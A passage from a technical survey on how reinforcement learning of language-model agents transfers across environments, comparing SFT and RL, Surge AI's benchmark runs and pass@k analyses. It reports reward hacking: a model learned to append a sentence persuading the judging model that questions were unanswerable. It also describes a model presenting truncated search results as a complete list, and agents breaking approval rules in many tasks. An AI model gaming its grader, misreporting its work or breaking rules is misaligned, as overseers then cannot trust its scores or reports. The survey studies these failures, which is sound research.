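Their results on transfer were worse than those of Xi and colleagues. One of their two starting models had first imitated example rollouts from WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Reinforcement learning in one environment then raised its score there by 36 points, but lowered its score in the other environments by 4.4 points on average, with a drop in all 12 combinations of training and test environment. Transfer may have been negative here and positive for Xi and colleagues because the model families differed, or because a model with some practice in an environment has more to lose there. *State2State*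 (2026) also found little transfer from ScienceWorld's human-written tasks to ALFWorld, although the two environments have much in common.

Similarity was a poor guide to which training environment would do the least damage. ALFWorld resembles ScienceWorld, yet training on Sokoban's abstract grids left a higher ScienceWorld score (13%) than training on ALFWorld did (10%). Liu and colleagues noticed that the better training environments had longer observations and needed longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish a correlation, so they tested observation length directly by adding irrelevant text to what the model read in half of the rollouts, such as a monitor in the ALFWorld house displaying a random shopping page. The average score in other environments rose in all six comparisons, by 1 to 5 points. For the refund report, the equivalent would be leaving newsletters and unrelated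 threads in the mailbox, which costs almost nothing.

Written reasoning mattered much more. Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained two copies of the starting model on ALFWorld, one that reasoned step by step and one that output only actions. The action-only copy scored 77% on ALFWorld, against 73% for the copy that reasoned, but only 0.8% on WebShop, against 15.2%.

### Training in several environments and forgetting

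A model learns little about environments it hasn't trained in, so a developer can train it in each of them in turn, but it may forget the earlier ones. Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in one environment and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments.

A second stage of training lowered scores in the first environment by only 2 points on average. WebShop scores never fell by more than 1.4 points. The largest drop was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA.

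Training in one environment first did not generally raise a model's final score in a second. Xi and colleagues say that sequential training matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone, but in their results it did better in only 5 of the 20 pairs and was 2.3 points worse on average. A model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI reached 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for one trained only in BabyAI.

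Models also lost skills gained through transfer more easily than skills they had trained on directly. Training in TextCraft had raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 38.3, but further training in BabyAI lowered it to 23.0, below its starting point. The order of training also mattered. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0.

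Xi and colleagues then compared training in all five environments one after another with training on a random mixture of them. The results were similar, though there was somewhat more forgetting of ALFWorld and SearchQA in the long sequences. They tried only a few of the 120 possible orders. Every test environment was also in the mixture, so this comparison can't show whether training on varied environments helps in a new one. The scaling experiments described earlier are relevant to that question, as is *Rufus-Air* (2026), which reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside tests of tool use after training across 1,000 synthetic environments.

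Liu and colleagues found more severe forgetting. Their other starting model reached 34.4% on WebShop after just 20 steps of reinforcement learning, then fell to 15.0% after training on Sokoban. Xi and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving before moving on, so a briefly learned skill may be easier to lose, though the two studies also used different models.

The starting model with the imitation stage lost much less of its WebShop performance, falling only from 38.3% to 34.0% after the same Sokoban training. But its imitation examples had not included Sokoban, and WebShop training lowered its Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the model without the imitation stage stayed at about 12.5%. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning therefore seems to protect performance in the environments it covers but make performance in others easier to lose. *TSRL* (2026)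 warns that later reinforcement learning may not fully recover the abilities such a stage erases.

### Between checkable and open-ended work

A program can check the total in the refund report but not the summary for the finance director. It is hard to tell from ordinary training runs whether practice on checkable work improves work that a program can't check, because developers usually change the tasks and the reward together. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied them separately.

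Each run trained a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts, using the same algorithm (PPO). The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from checking the response against a stored answer or from a reward model that was not given the answer. The table gives scores on a mathematics test (MATH500), a programming test (HumanEval) and AlpacaEval 2, in which a judging model compares conversational answers.

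| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Transfer ran mostly from chat to mathematics and programming. Training on chat improved both about as much as training on mathematics did, whereas training on mathematics with an answer check raised conversational quality to only about half the level that chat training reached. Switching from the answer check to the reward model added just 4.4 points of conversational quality on mathematics prompts and 12.7 on the broader questions. Yin and colleagues infer that the choice of reward matters when the prompts allow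 answers to differ in more than the final result. They did not test chat training with an answer check, because chat requests have no stored answers to check against.

The conversation scores depend heavily on the judge. With Google's Gemini as judge, the chat-trained model scored 21.9 instead of 61.2 and the mathematics-trained one 8.9 instead of 29.9, though the order stayed the same. The mathematics prompts contained almost no programming, yet training on them raised the programming score by 24 points, which suggests that nearly any reinforcement learning drew out abilities this base model already had. A model that has been through other post-training would gain less in this way.

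Training on an even mix of mathematics and chat prompts, all scored by the reward model, worked well, with scores of 78.6 in mathematics and 54.0 in conversation. The results of training in stages depended more on order. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave the best mathematics score of any 4-billion-parameter run (83.2) but a conversation score of 48.8, while adding mathematics after chat lowered the conversation score from 61.2 to 52.2. These staged runs had twice as much training.

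Yin and colleagues tested only single answers without tools, so the pattern may not hold for office work. If it does, a developer that trains only on checks of totals and file formats shouldn't expect good summaries and should add some open-ended tasks with a judge, though reward models bring the gaming problems described earlier.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same problems

Many developers expect reinforcement learning to transfer better than supervised fine-tuning. An influential source for this view is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, a card game and street navigation. They then changed a rule in each task for the test. In the card game, the model combines the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in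 the test. The navigation model learned compass directions, such as "north", and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

| Test with the changed rule | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (share of steps correct) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (share of steps correct) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

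The gap is large, but in the card game most of it comes from supervised fine-tuning making the model worse. Reinforcement learning added only 3 or 3.5 points there. It also depended on some initial fine-tuning, which the starting model in the table had already had. Without it, every reinforcement learning run on the text card game failed because the original model's rambling answers couldn't be scored. Starting from a model with too much fine-tuning also failed.

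Chu and colleagues matched supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on compute but not on data. Their reinforcement learning setup also gave the model the grader's comments and let it try again within a rollout. The score under the changed card rule rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking and by 0.5 with one, so practice at using feedback may account for part of reinforcement learning's advantage.

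Later papers question the comparison because of the data used for fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of fine-tuning's failure to generalize to training on a single wording of the instructions. When the examples included varied instructions and worked reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used no long reasoning examples, and that many such studies measure whether a model keeps old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones.

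*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on matched amounts of data. Such comparisons usually give fine-tuning one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning here used eight rollouts per problem. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on 12 other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct rollouts, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, came close to that average. Fine-tuning on all 138,000 rollouts, including the wrong ones, matched it, and the best mixture of sources did slightly better. On a second model, the best mixture and reinforcement learning were effectively tied, at 42.6 and 42.5.

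This approach may not save much money, because the best fine-tuning data came largely from the model that had already been through reinforcement learning. A developer could get solutions from a larger model without that step, but they transferred less well (39.7 on the second model). The result is evidence that much of the transfer depends on the range of solutions in the data, and reinforcement learning remains a good way to produce that range.

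### The same comparison on agent tasks

*PivotRL* (2026), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, compares two ways of training a larger model, a Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, on multi-step work. Both start from the same prompts and expert rollouts. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the rollouts. PivotRL stops an expert rollout at one turn, has the model propose several next actions, and rewards any that a grader accepts as equivalent to the expert's. It trains only on turns where some proposals pass and others fail. On one customer-service test and one software benchmark, the proposals all passed or all failed at 71% of randomly chosen turns.

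NVIDIA's researchers trained models separately in four areas. The last two columns of the table below show the average change on seven tests of other abilities, including mathematics, competitive programming and general knowledge.

| Training area and test | Starting model | Fine-tuning | PivotRL | Other abilities, fine-tuning | Other abilities, PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools (τ²-Bench) | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
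| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 | −6.1 | +0.9 |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench) | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 | −29.1 | −0.8 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

PivotRL did better in three of the four areas, and fine-tuning did better at software repair. Fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 9.8 points across eight tests, but most of that loss came from the command-line run, which cut the score on a mathematics competition from 86 to 22. A drop that large may reflect something particular to that run's data or settings, though fine-tuning also caused smaller losses in two other areas.

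The right-hand column also shows retention of abilities rather than transfer. Training in customer service made the model neither better nor worse at mathematics.

*PivotRL* offers a mathematical reason. With a pass/fail reward r and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the ideal updated probability of an action a is

π_new(a) ∝ π_start(a) · e^(r(a)/β)

Suppose the model would write one good database query with probability 0.4, another good one with 0.2, and bad ones with 0.4. If e^(1/β) is 4, the update multiplies the probabilities of both good queries by 4 and rescales, giving about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The first good query remains twice as likely as the second. Imitating an expert who wrote the second would raise the probability of that exact wording and lower that of everything else, including the equally good first query. The theorem treats each situation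 separately, but in a real network all situations share the same weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training on queries won't change how the model does mathematics.

When the grader accepted only the expert's exact words, a model that practised on its own proposals scored 57.3 on customer service, slightly below fine-tuning, and in preliminary tests it kept its other abilities no better than a fine-tuned model did. An overly strict grader can therefore remove the main benefit of the method. PivotRL also used extra compute to generate and score proposals, so the comparison with fine-tuning matches data but not compute. PivotRL trains on single turns, so its results are indirect evidence about training on whole rollouts.

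### Why the results may not carry over to current systems

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 11 billion parameters, far weaker than those that leading developers now train. A model that starts at 29 out of 100 in a simulated shop has to learn basic skills such as how to phrase a search. A stronger model already has these skills, so both the gains in the training environment and the harm to performance in others could be smaller. It could also have broader skills that training in one environment improves across all of them. Average gains in other environments were similar for the two model sizes that Xi and colleagues used, at 3.3 and 3.4 points. Training runs on much larger models, tested on outside benchmarks, are better evidence of how transfer changes with scale.

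The environments are simple as well. WebShop has two kinds of action, search and click, and SearchQA has search and answer. The turn limit in training ranged from 5 to 30, and nothing in these environments resembles an approval rule or a spreadsheet that another department relies on. Failure to transfer from a grid of rooms to a shop is therefore weak evidence about transfer between two office jobs that share a mailbox and a database.

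Expense claims in the same software as the refund report fall between the two cases Xi and colleagues measured. The applications would be familiar, as in the tests of easy and hard tasks, but the job and its rules would be new. Transfer could be anywhere between their strong and weak results. A developer can measure it by training a model without expense claims and then testing it on them.

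## Training runs tested on outside benchmarks

Several groups have trained larger models on realistic multi-step work and tested them on benchmarks that other organisations built. The most detailed reports come from Surge AI, which sells training tasks and so has a commercial interest in showing that they work.

### Why held-out tasks are weak evidence

Developers often train a model on some of an environment's tasks and test it on the rest. A higher score on the test tasks can't come from memorising individual training tasks, but it is still weak evidence of general skill, because both sets of tasks use the same tools, data formats and grader.

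In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, a simulated computer-parts shop, the order search returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for one product, it got ten results, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. Training could teach a model that this tool stops at ten, or it could teach the model to check whether any list is complete. Both lessons would raise the score on held-out Corecraft tasks, but only the second would help in another company's software.

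Using the same grader for training and testing is a bigger danger. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Scale AI, another data vendor, on questions about legal contracts. The model learned to end its answers with a sentence telling the judging model that the question was unanswerable. Between steps 100 and 300, its accuracy rose from 71% to 90% under the original judge but fell from 56% to 32% under a judge with better instructions. Held-out questions would not have exposed this if the original judge had scored them too. All the gains the paper reports are on Scale AI's clients' own task sets.

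*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends keeping whole environments out of training, as well as individual tasks. An outside benchmark also has tasks and graders made by other people, so a quirk the model learned in training should rarely help. Results on an outside benchmark that resembles the training tasks are still weaker evidence than results on one from a different line of work.

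### Customer support

In the Corecraft run, published in February 2026, Surge trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a simulated company. The company has more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and policies, and the model could use 23 tools. It made 16 attempts at each task. A judging model compared each final response with an expert's rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Surge made one training pass through the tasks and held out another 150 for testing.

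| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks, all criteria met | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL, single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon, long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

τ²-Bench Retail is an outside test, but it covers much the same job as the training tasks. Toolathlon is further away, with tasks such as managing servers and grading coursework. Surge ran its 108 tasks three times, and the trained model solved 19 of them every time, compared with 10 for the starting model. The average gain of 6.8 points is about seven tasks.

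Surge says that realistic workflows, varied tasks and expert rubrics caused the transfer. The obvious way to test this is to train on a simplified or machine-generated version of the same company, which Surge left to future work.

### From office work to software repair

Surge's second run tested whether training transferred to a different kind of work. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web searches and the command line, but no software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30–40 turns, and a program graded the files and records at the end.

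The starting model rarely completed a task even in four attempts, which left too few successes for reinforcement learning to learn from. The researchers therefore first used supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 high-scoring rollouts from another model, Kimi K2.6. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same tasks, with eight rollouts per task.

The reward was the share of criteria met, s, with a minimum for effort in weak attempts:

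reward = s if s ≥ 0.5; otherwise the larger of s and e

The effort score e gives 0.05 for each tool call up to six, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using a variety of tools, for a maximum of 0.40. If one attempt at a refund report meets one criterion in ten and another meets four, both get 0.40 as long as they earn the full effort score. This floor rewards a model for continuing to work and finishing properly even when it meets few criteria, but it hides some differences in how much the model got right.

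| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4, function calling | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, command line | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The SWE-Bench Pro result is the most striking because the training tasks included no code repair. The gain is about 42 of 731 tasks. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 10 points for the gain. OpenAI's audit found that many of the benchmark's graders are faulty, but the same graders scored both models.

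The cause of the gain is less clear. The 3,000 examples from Kimi K2.6 may have taught the model useful working habits, but Mehta and colleagues evaluated the model only after both stages and did no run without the effort floor. An earlier evaluation on Toolathlon's office tasks showed a rise from 0% to 16.5%, some of which may have come from the model becoming more likely to attempt and finish the work.

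Toolathlon is also only partly independent of the training run. It inspired the training collection, which reused some of its tools, and the researchers considered its leaderboard when choosing the starting model and the teacher. None of its tasks or graders were used in training.

A second training pass over the 363 tasks brought no improvement, and performance got worse by the third. Mehta and colleagues suspect overfitting and think more varied tasks would help more than further repetition.

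### Coding, with reinforcement learning alone

The October 2026 run avoided the problem of two training stages because Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with about a trillion parameters, using only reinforcement learning. Training made one pass through 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks, with eight rollouts per task. The reward was the gated partial credit described earlier, which falls to zero if the model breaks existing behaviour.

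They then tested the model on six benchmarks, four of which came out after Surge had collected the training tasks. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the gain in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-swe-agent | 60.1% (439 of 731) | 64.8% (474 of 731) | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 31.0% (35 of 113) | 43.4% (49 of 113) | −0.2 to 24.4 |
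| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% (60 of 89) | 82.0% (73 of 89) | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4% (1 of 74) | 12.1% (8 of 66) | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0% (0 of 66) | 7.6% (5 of 66) | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 5.0% (1 of 20) | 25.0% (5 of 20) | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, so those gains could be due to chance. The researchers combined the results with a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the two models within each benchmark and then pools the differences. They left out Terminal-Bench 3 because version 4 reuses most of its tasks. If training had made no difference, a pooled gap this large would arise less than once in a thousand times (p = 0.0007). The estimated average gain was 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0. For the three task sets released after the data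 was collected, p was 0.004.

The test accounts for random variation in the benchmark results but not in training. Surge trained only one model, and another training run on the same tasks might have produced a better or worse one.

On the hardest benchmarks, the trained model still failed most of the time. It solved 5 of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 and 5 of 20 on SWE-Marathon, where the tasks involve building complete systems and may take many hours. The researchers excluded eight Terminal-Bench 3 attempts that failed because of the harness. Counting them as failures would reduce the score from 12.1% to 10.8%.

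The evidence that the skills carry over to a new harness is weaker than the two large gains suggest. Training used a simple command-line loop modelled on mini-swe-agent, so only Terminus 2 and Claude Code were really new. SWE-Marathon has 20 tasks. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the researchers took the starting model's score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis instead of running the model themselves. Such scores can differ between laboratories, and on DeepSWE the starting model got 31.0% on the public leaderboard but 26.5% in Surge's own run.

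### One dataset at a time

A fourth Surge study, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026), has better controls. Mehta and Chen trained five copies of a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, each on a different set of tasks and without supervised fine-tuning. They ran the starting model themselves on every headline benchmark, with the same harness and settings as the trained copy.

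The table shows results for the copy trained on coding.

| Test | Before | After | Gain and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% | +5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
| DeepSWE | 27.9% | 32.6% | +4.7 (−0.7 to 9.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harness used in training | 63.9% | 70.3% | +6.3 (2.4 to 10.6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminus 2 | 65.8% | 67.4% | +1.6 (−2.2 to 5.4) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.3% | 72.8% | −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.8) |

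Most of the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 disappeared under Terminus 2, the harness in which the October model had scored 14.6 points above its public baseline. The intervals overlap, so the difference between harnesses may be partly due to chance. But the result is a reason to doubt that training in one harness reliably improves performance in another.

Transfer between kinds of office work was stronger. AutomationBench tests workflows across business applications, which the model had never used in training. After one copy trained only on questions about PDF documents, its pass rate on the benchmark rose from 13.5% to 21.5%. A copy trained on tool use in simulated companies improved more, from 14.8% to 27.5%.

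The document-trained copy also broke at least one rule in more of the tasks, 40.0% compared with 34.7% before training. For the copy trained on tool use, the share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. This is probably because the tool-use tasks penalised forbidden changes, while the document tasks gave the model nothing it could damage. For refund reports, this would mean that practice at finding figures can improve a model's work without making it more likely to keep to approval limits.

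### Changes in how the models worked

Surge also compared transcripts from before and after training. Before the October run, Kimi K2.7 Code was often close to a solution. Half of its 83 failed attempts on DeepSWE passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 written requirements, it put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put the functions where the task required and passed all the tests.

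In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) measured the office-trained model's behaviour on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that it tested its work more.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ran a formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Attempts that edited code after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Retrieved text the model had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
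| Average lines of code added | 415.5 | 111.7 |

In one library-catalogue task, the starting model read part of a spreadsheet, saved a list of 44 books and checked only that list. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and found the same 347 authors in both before continuing.

The November study found a similar change on AutomationBench. One task was to send clients account statements under the company's standard policy. The starting model never opened the inbox, where a manager had set a minimum balance, and sent one statement too many. The tool-use copy read the policy first. Across all tasks, the starting model opened neither the inbox nor Slack, a workplace chat application, in 74.3% of cases, compared with 41.2% for the tool-use copy.

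Training shortened attempts on two benchmarks and lengthened them on a third. The median attempt by the October model fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. After Corecraft training, the average Toolathlon attempt grew from 27.9 turns to 33.2. Attempts may get shorter because the model makes fewer mistakes, or longer because it checks its work more carefully.

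The individual cases are weaker evidence than the counts. Surge's researchers mainly chose tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model passed. Two attempts by the same model would also produce some pairs like this, and the failed attempt would contain mistakes that the successful one avoided. A fairer comparison would also include tasks on which the trained model did worse.

Ritchie and colleagues analysed 103 such cases, using Claude Opus 4.8 to trace each failure and then checking its reports against the transcripts. They picked the published examples for clarity. Twelve cases are held-out office tasks that only the trained model passed, which conflicts with its reported score of 27.5% on 40 tasks, or 11 passes in total. Another 77 are from SWE-Bench Pro, where the net gain was about 42 tasks. If both figures come from the same evaluation, the trained model also failed about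 35 tasks that the starting model had solved.

The measurements on all 731 tasks avoid this selection problem, but they don't prove that more testing caused the higher score, because training changed many of the model's behaviors at once.

### Runs by other groups

No outside group appears to have repeated any of Surge's runs. But other researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, mostly cheap generated ones, improves results on outside benchmarks.

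*Agent World Model* (2026) reports training small Qwen3 models on 3,315 generated tasks in 526 environments. Generating 100 environments cost about $57. The table compares the resulting 8-billion-parameter model with one trained on EnvScaler, another set of generated environments.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, function calling | 53.8% | 65.9% | 36.8% |
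| τ²-Bench, customer service | 26.4% | 33.5% | 39.4% |
| MCP-Universe, real online tools | 6.7% | 11.2% | 5.6% |

EnvScaler looks like the better training set on τ²-Bench and the worse one on the other two benchmarks. The researchers suggest that it was built from existing tasks that may overlap with τ²-Bench. A developer that tested on only one outside benchmark could easily have chosen the wrong set.

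Cheap, generated tasks can also produce gains as large as those from expert-built ones. *Rufus-Air* reports a 9.8-point gain on τ²-Bench's retail tasks from training on about 2,000 tasks filtered from the Agent World Model collection. Corecraft's expert-built tasks added 7.4 points on the same benchmark's retail tasks. The models and training methods differ, so this doesn't show that generated tasks are better, but it does mean that Corecraft's gain alone can't justify the price of expert-built tasks.

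Results on a stronger starting model were less encouraging. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), from several universities and the Chinese company Tencent, trained Qwen3.8-27B on 1,516 generated office environments. Its AutomationBench score rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps, then stayed in that range. The training reward kept climbing, so the reward alone would have suggested continued progress. Only one of 18 comparisons between trained and starting models was statistically significant.

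Two other studies tested models trained in generated environments on long or unfamiliar work. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), in all five attempts, the trained model ran several simulated online shops for a year without going bankrupt. The attempts took 1,147 to 1,825 turns, compared with an average of about 60 in the generated environments. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on 400 function-calling examples raised the average score on outside tests by only about one point.

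*ASTRA* (2026) reports separate results for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Surge's office run combined. Both stages improved its models on tool-use benchmarks, and reinforcement learning contributed more. This makes it plausible that reinforcement learning also mattered in Surge's run, though the models and tasks were different.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from reasoning models that don't use tools. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose 2.9 points in the subjects that training covered but fell 3.2 points in others. One programming model gained 30 points in programming and lost 23 in other subjects.

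Hu and colleagues then trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming or knowledge-based questions. Training on mathematics or programming improved results in the other but did little for law, finance or medicine. Most of these models were small, like those in which Xi and colleagues found weak transfer between simple environments. Nearly all of Surge's benchmarks involve following detailed instructions or using tools, so they are also closer to its training tasks than law is to mathematics.

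### The comparisons that are still missing

Repeating the training would be fairly cheap for a company that already owns the tasks. The October run used about 13,800 rollouts. Mechanize's calculation implies a price of $1.50–7.50 per rollout, so the rollouts for one repeat would cost roughly $21,000–104,000, excluding the weight updates. Three or four runs with different random seeds would show how much of each gain depends on chance.

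Surge's runs also lack a control trained on cheaper tasks. Jiang and colleagues ran a small comparison of this kind with supervised fine-tuning. A model trained in environments based on real public datasets averaged 30.3% on AutomationBench, compared with 28.0% for one trained in environments with model-generated data. They trained only one model of each kind, and neither used tasks commissioned from experts.

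Testing the model between the office run's two training stages would have shown how much supervised fine-tuning had already achieved, and a separate run without the effort floor would have isolated the gain from rewarding persistence.

Surge's studies also show little about what the models may have lost. All six benchmarks in the October study test coding, and the November study tested each copy mainly on work related to its training. Neither included a broad test of unrelated abilities, such as medical knowledge or ordinary conversation, so either could have missed losses like those that Hu and colleagues found.

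## Repeated-sampling tests of whether new abilities appear

A model may score higher on a benchmark after training because it can solve new tasks, or because it more reliably solves tasks it could already solve occasionally. To distinguish the two, researchers run the starting model and the trained model on each task many times and check whether the starting model ever succeeds.

### How pass@k works

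The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a starting model passes each of ten office tasks 5% of the time. After training, it passes eight of them 60% of the time and never passes the other two. The table gives the average over the ten tasks.

| Attempts per task (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
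|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 48% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 80% |

With one attempt per task, the trained model does almost ten times better. The curves cross at about 32 attempts, and beyond that the starting model solves more tasks. Training made existing solutions more likely on eight tasks, but the trained model can no longer solve two tasks that the starting model could. If training had taught the model a task that the starting model could never do, the trained model would stay ahead on that task at any number of attempts. Curves that meet or cross at a large number of attempts therefore suggest that training added few new solutions, although losses on some tasks can offset gains on others in the average.

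Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in eight attempts, half of all selections of four attempts include the success, so the estimate of pass@4 is 50%.

### Crossing curves in mathematics and code

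In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to public models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the RLVR versions were trained on two standard mathematics datasets, using GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. Each model made as many as 1,024 attempts per problem, each in a single turn without tools.

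The trained models did better with few attempts, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar on programming problems and on geometry questions with images.

The lists of solved problems show the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including only one that the starting model had missed.

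Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on another 821.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
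| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

First-attempt success on the held-out problems nearly tripled, but the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43. Most of that loss came after step 150. At step 150, models trained with six different algorithms all had a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH500 (96.4–97.4%) than the starting model (96.2%). Early training seems to have barely changed how many problems the models could solve, and longer training reduced that number.

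The proposed explanation is that RLVR trains a model on its own attempts, so it can only reinforce solutions that appear among them. A starting model rarely writes anything that is both coherent and far from its usual patterns. A model trained to imitate the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner, scored higher than its starting model at every k. Supervised fine-tuning on a better model's work can therefore supply solutions that the student would not have found.

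### Lucky guesses and longer training

A model with many attempts can get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems the starting model seldom solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and found at least one sound solution for five of six. Programs are harder to guess because they have to pass every unit test.

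Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the objection further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting an attempt as a success only if a judging model also rated the reasoning correct and complete. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by DAPO, a pair that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The trained model stayed ahead under the stricter count on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for all k up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier sets, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

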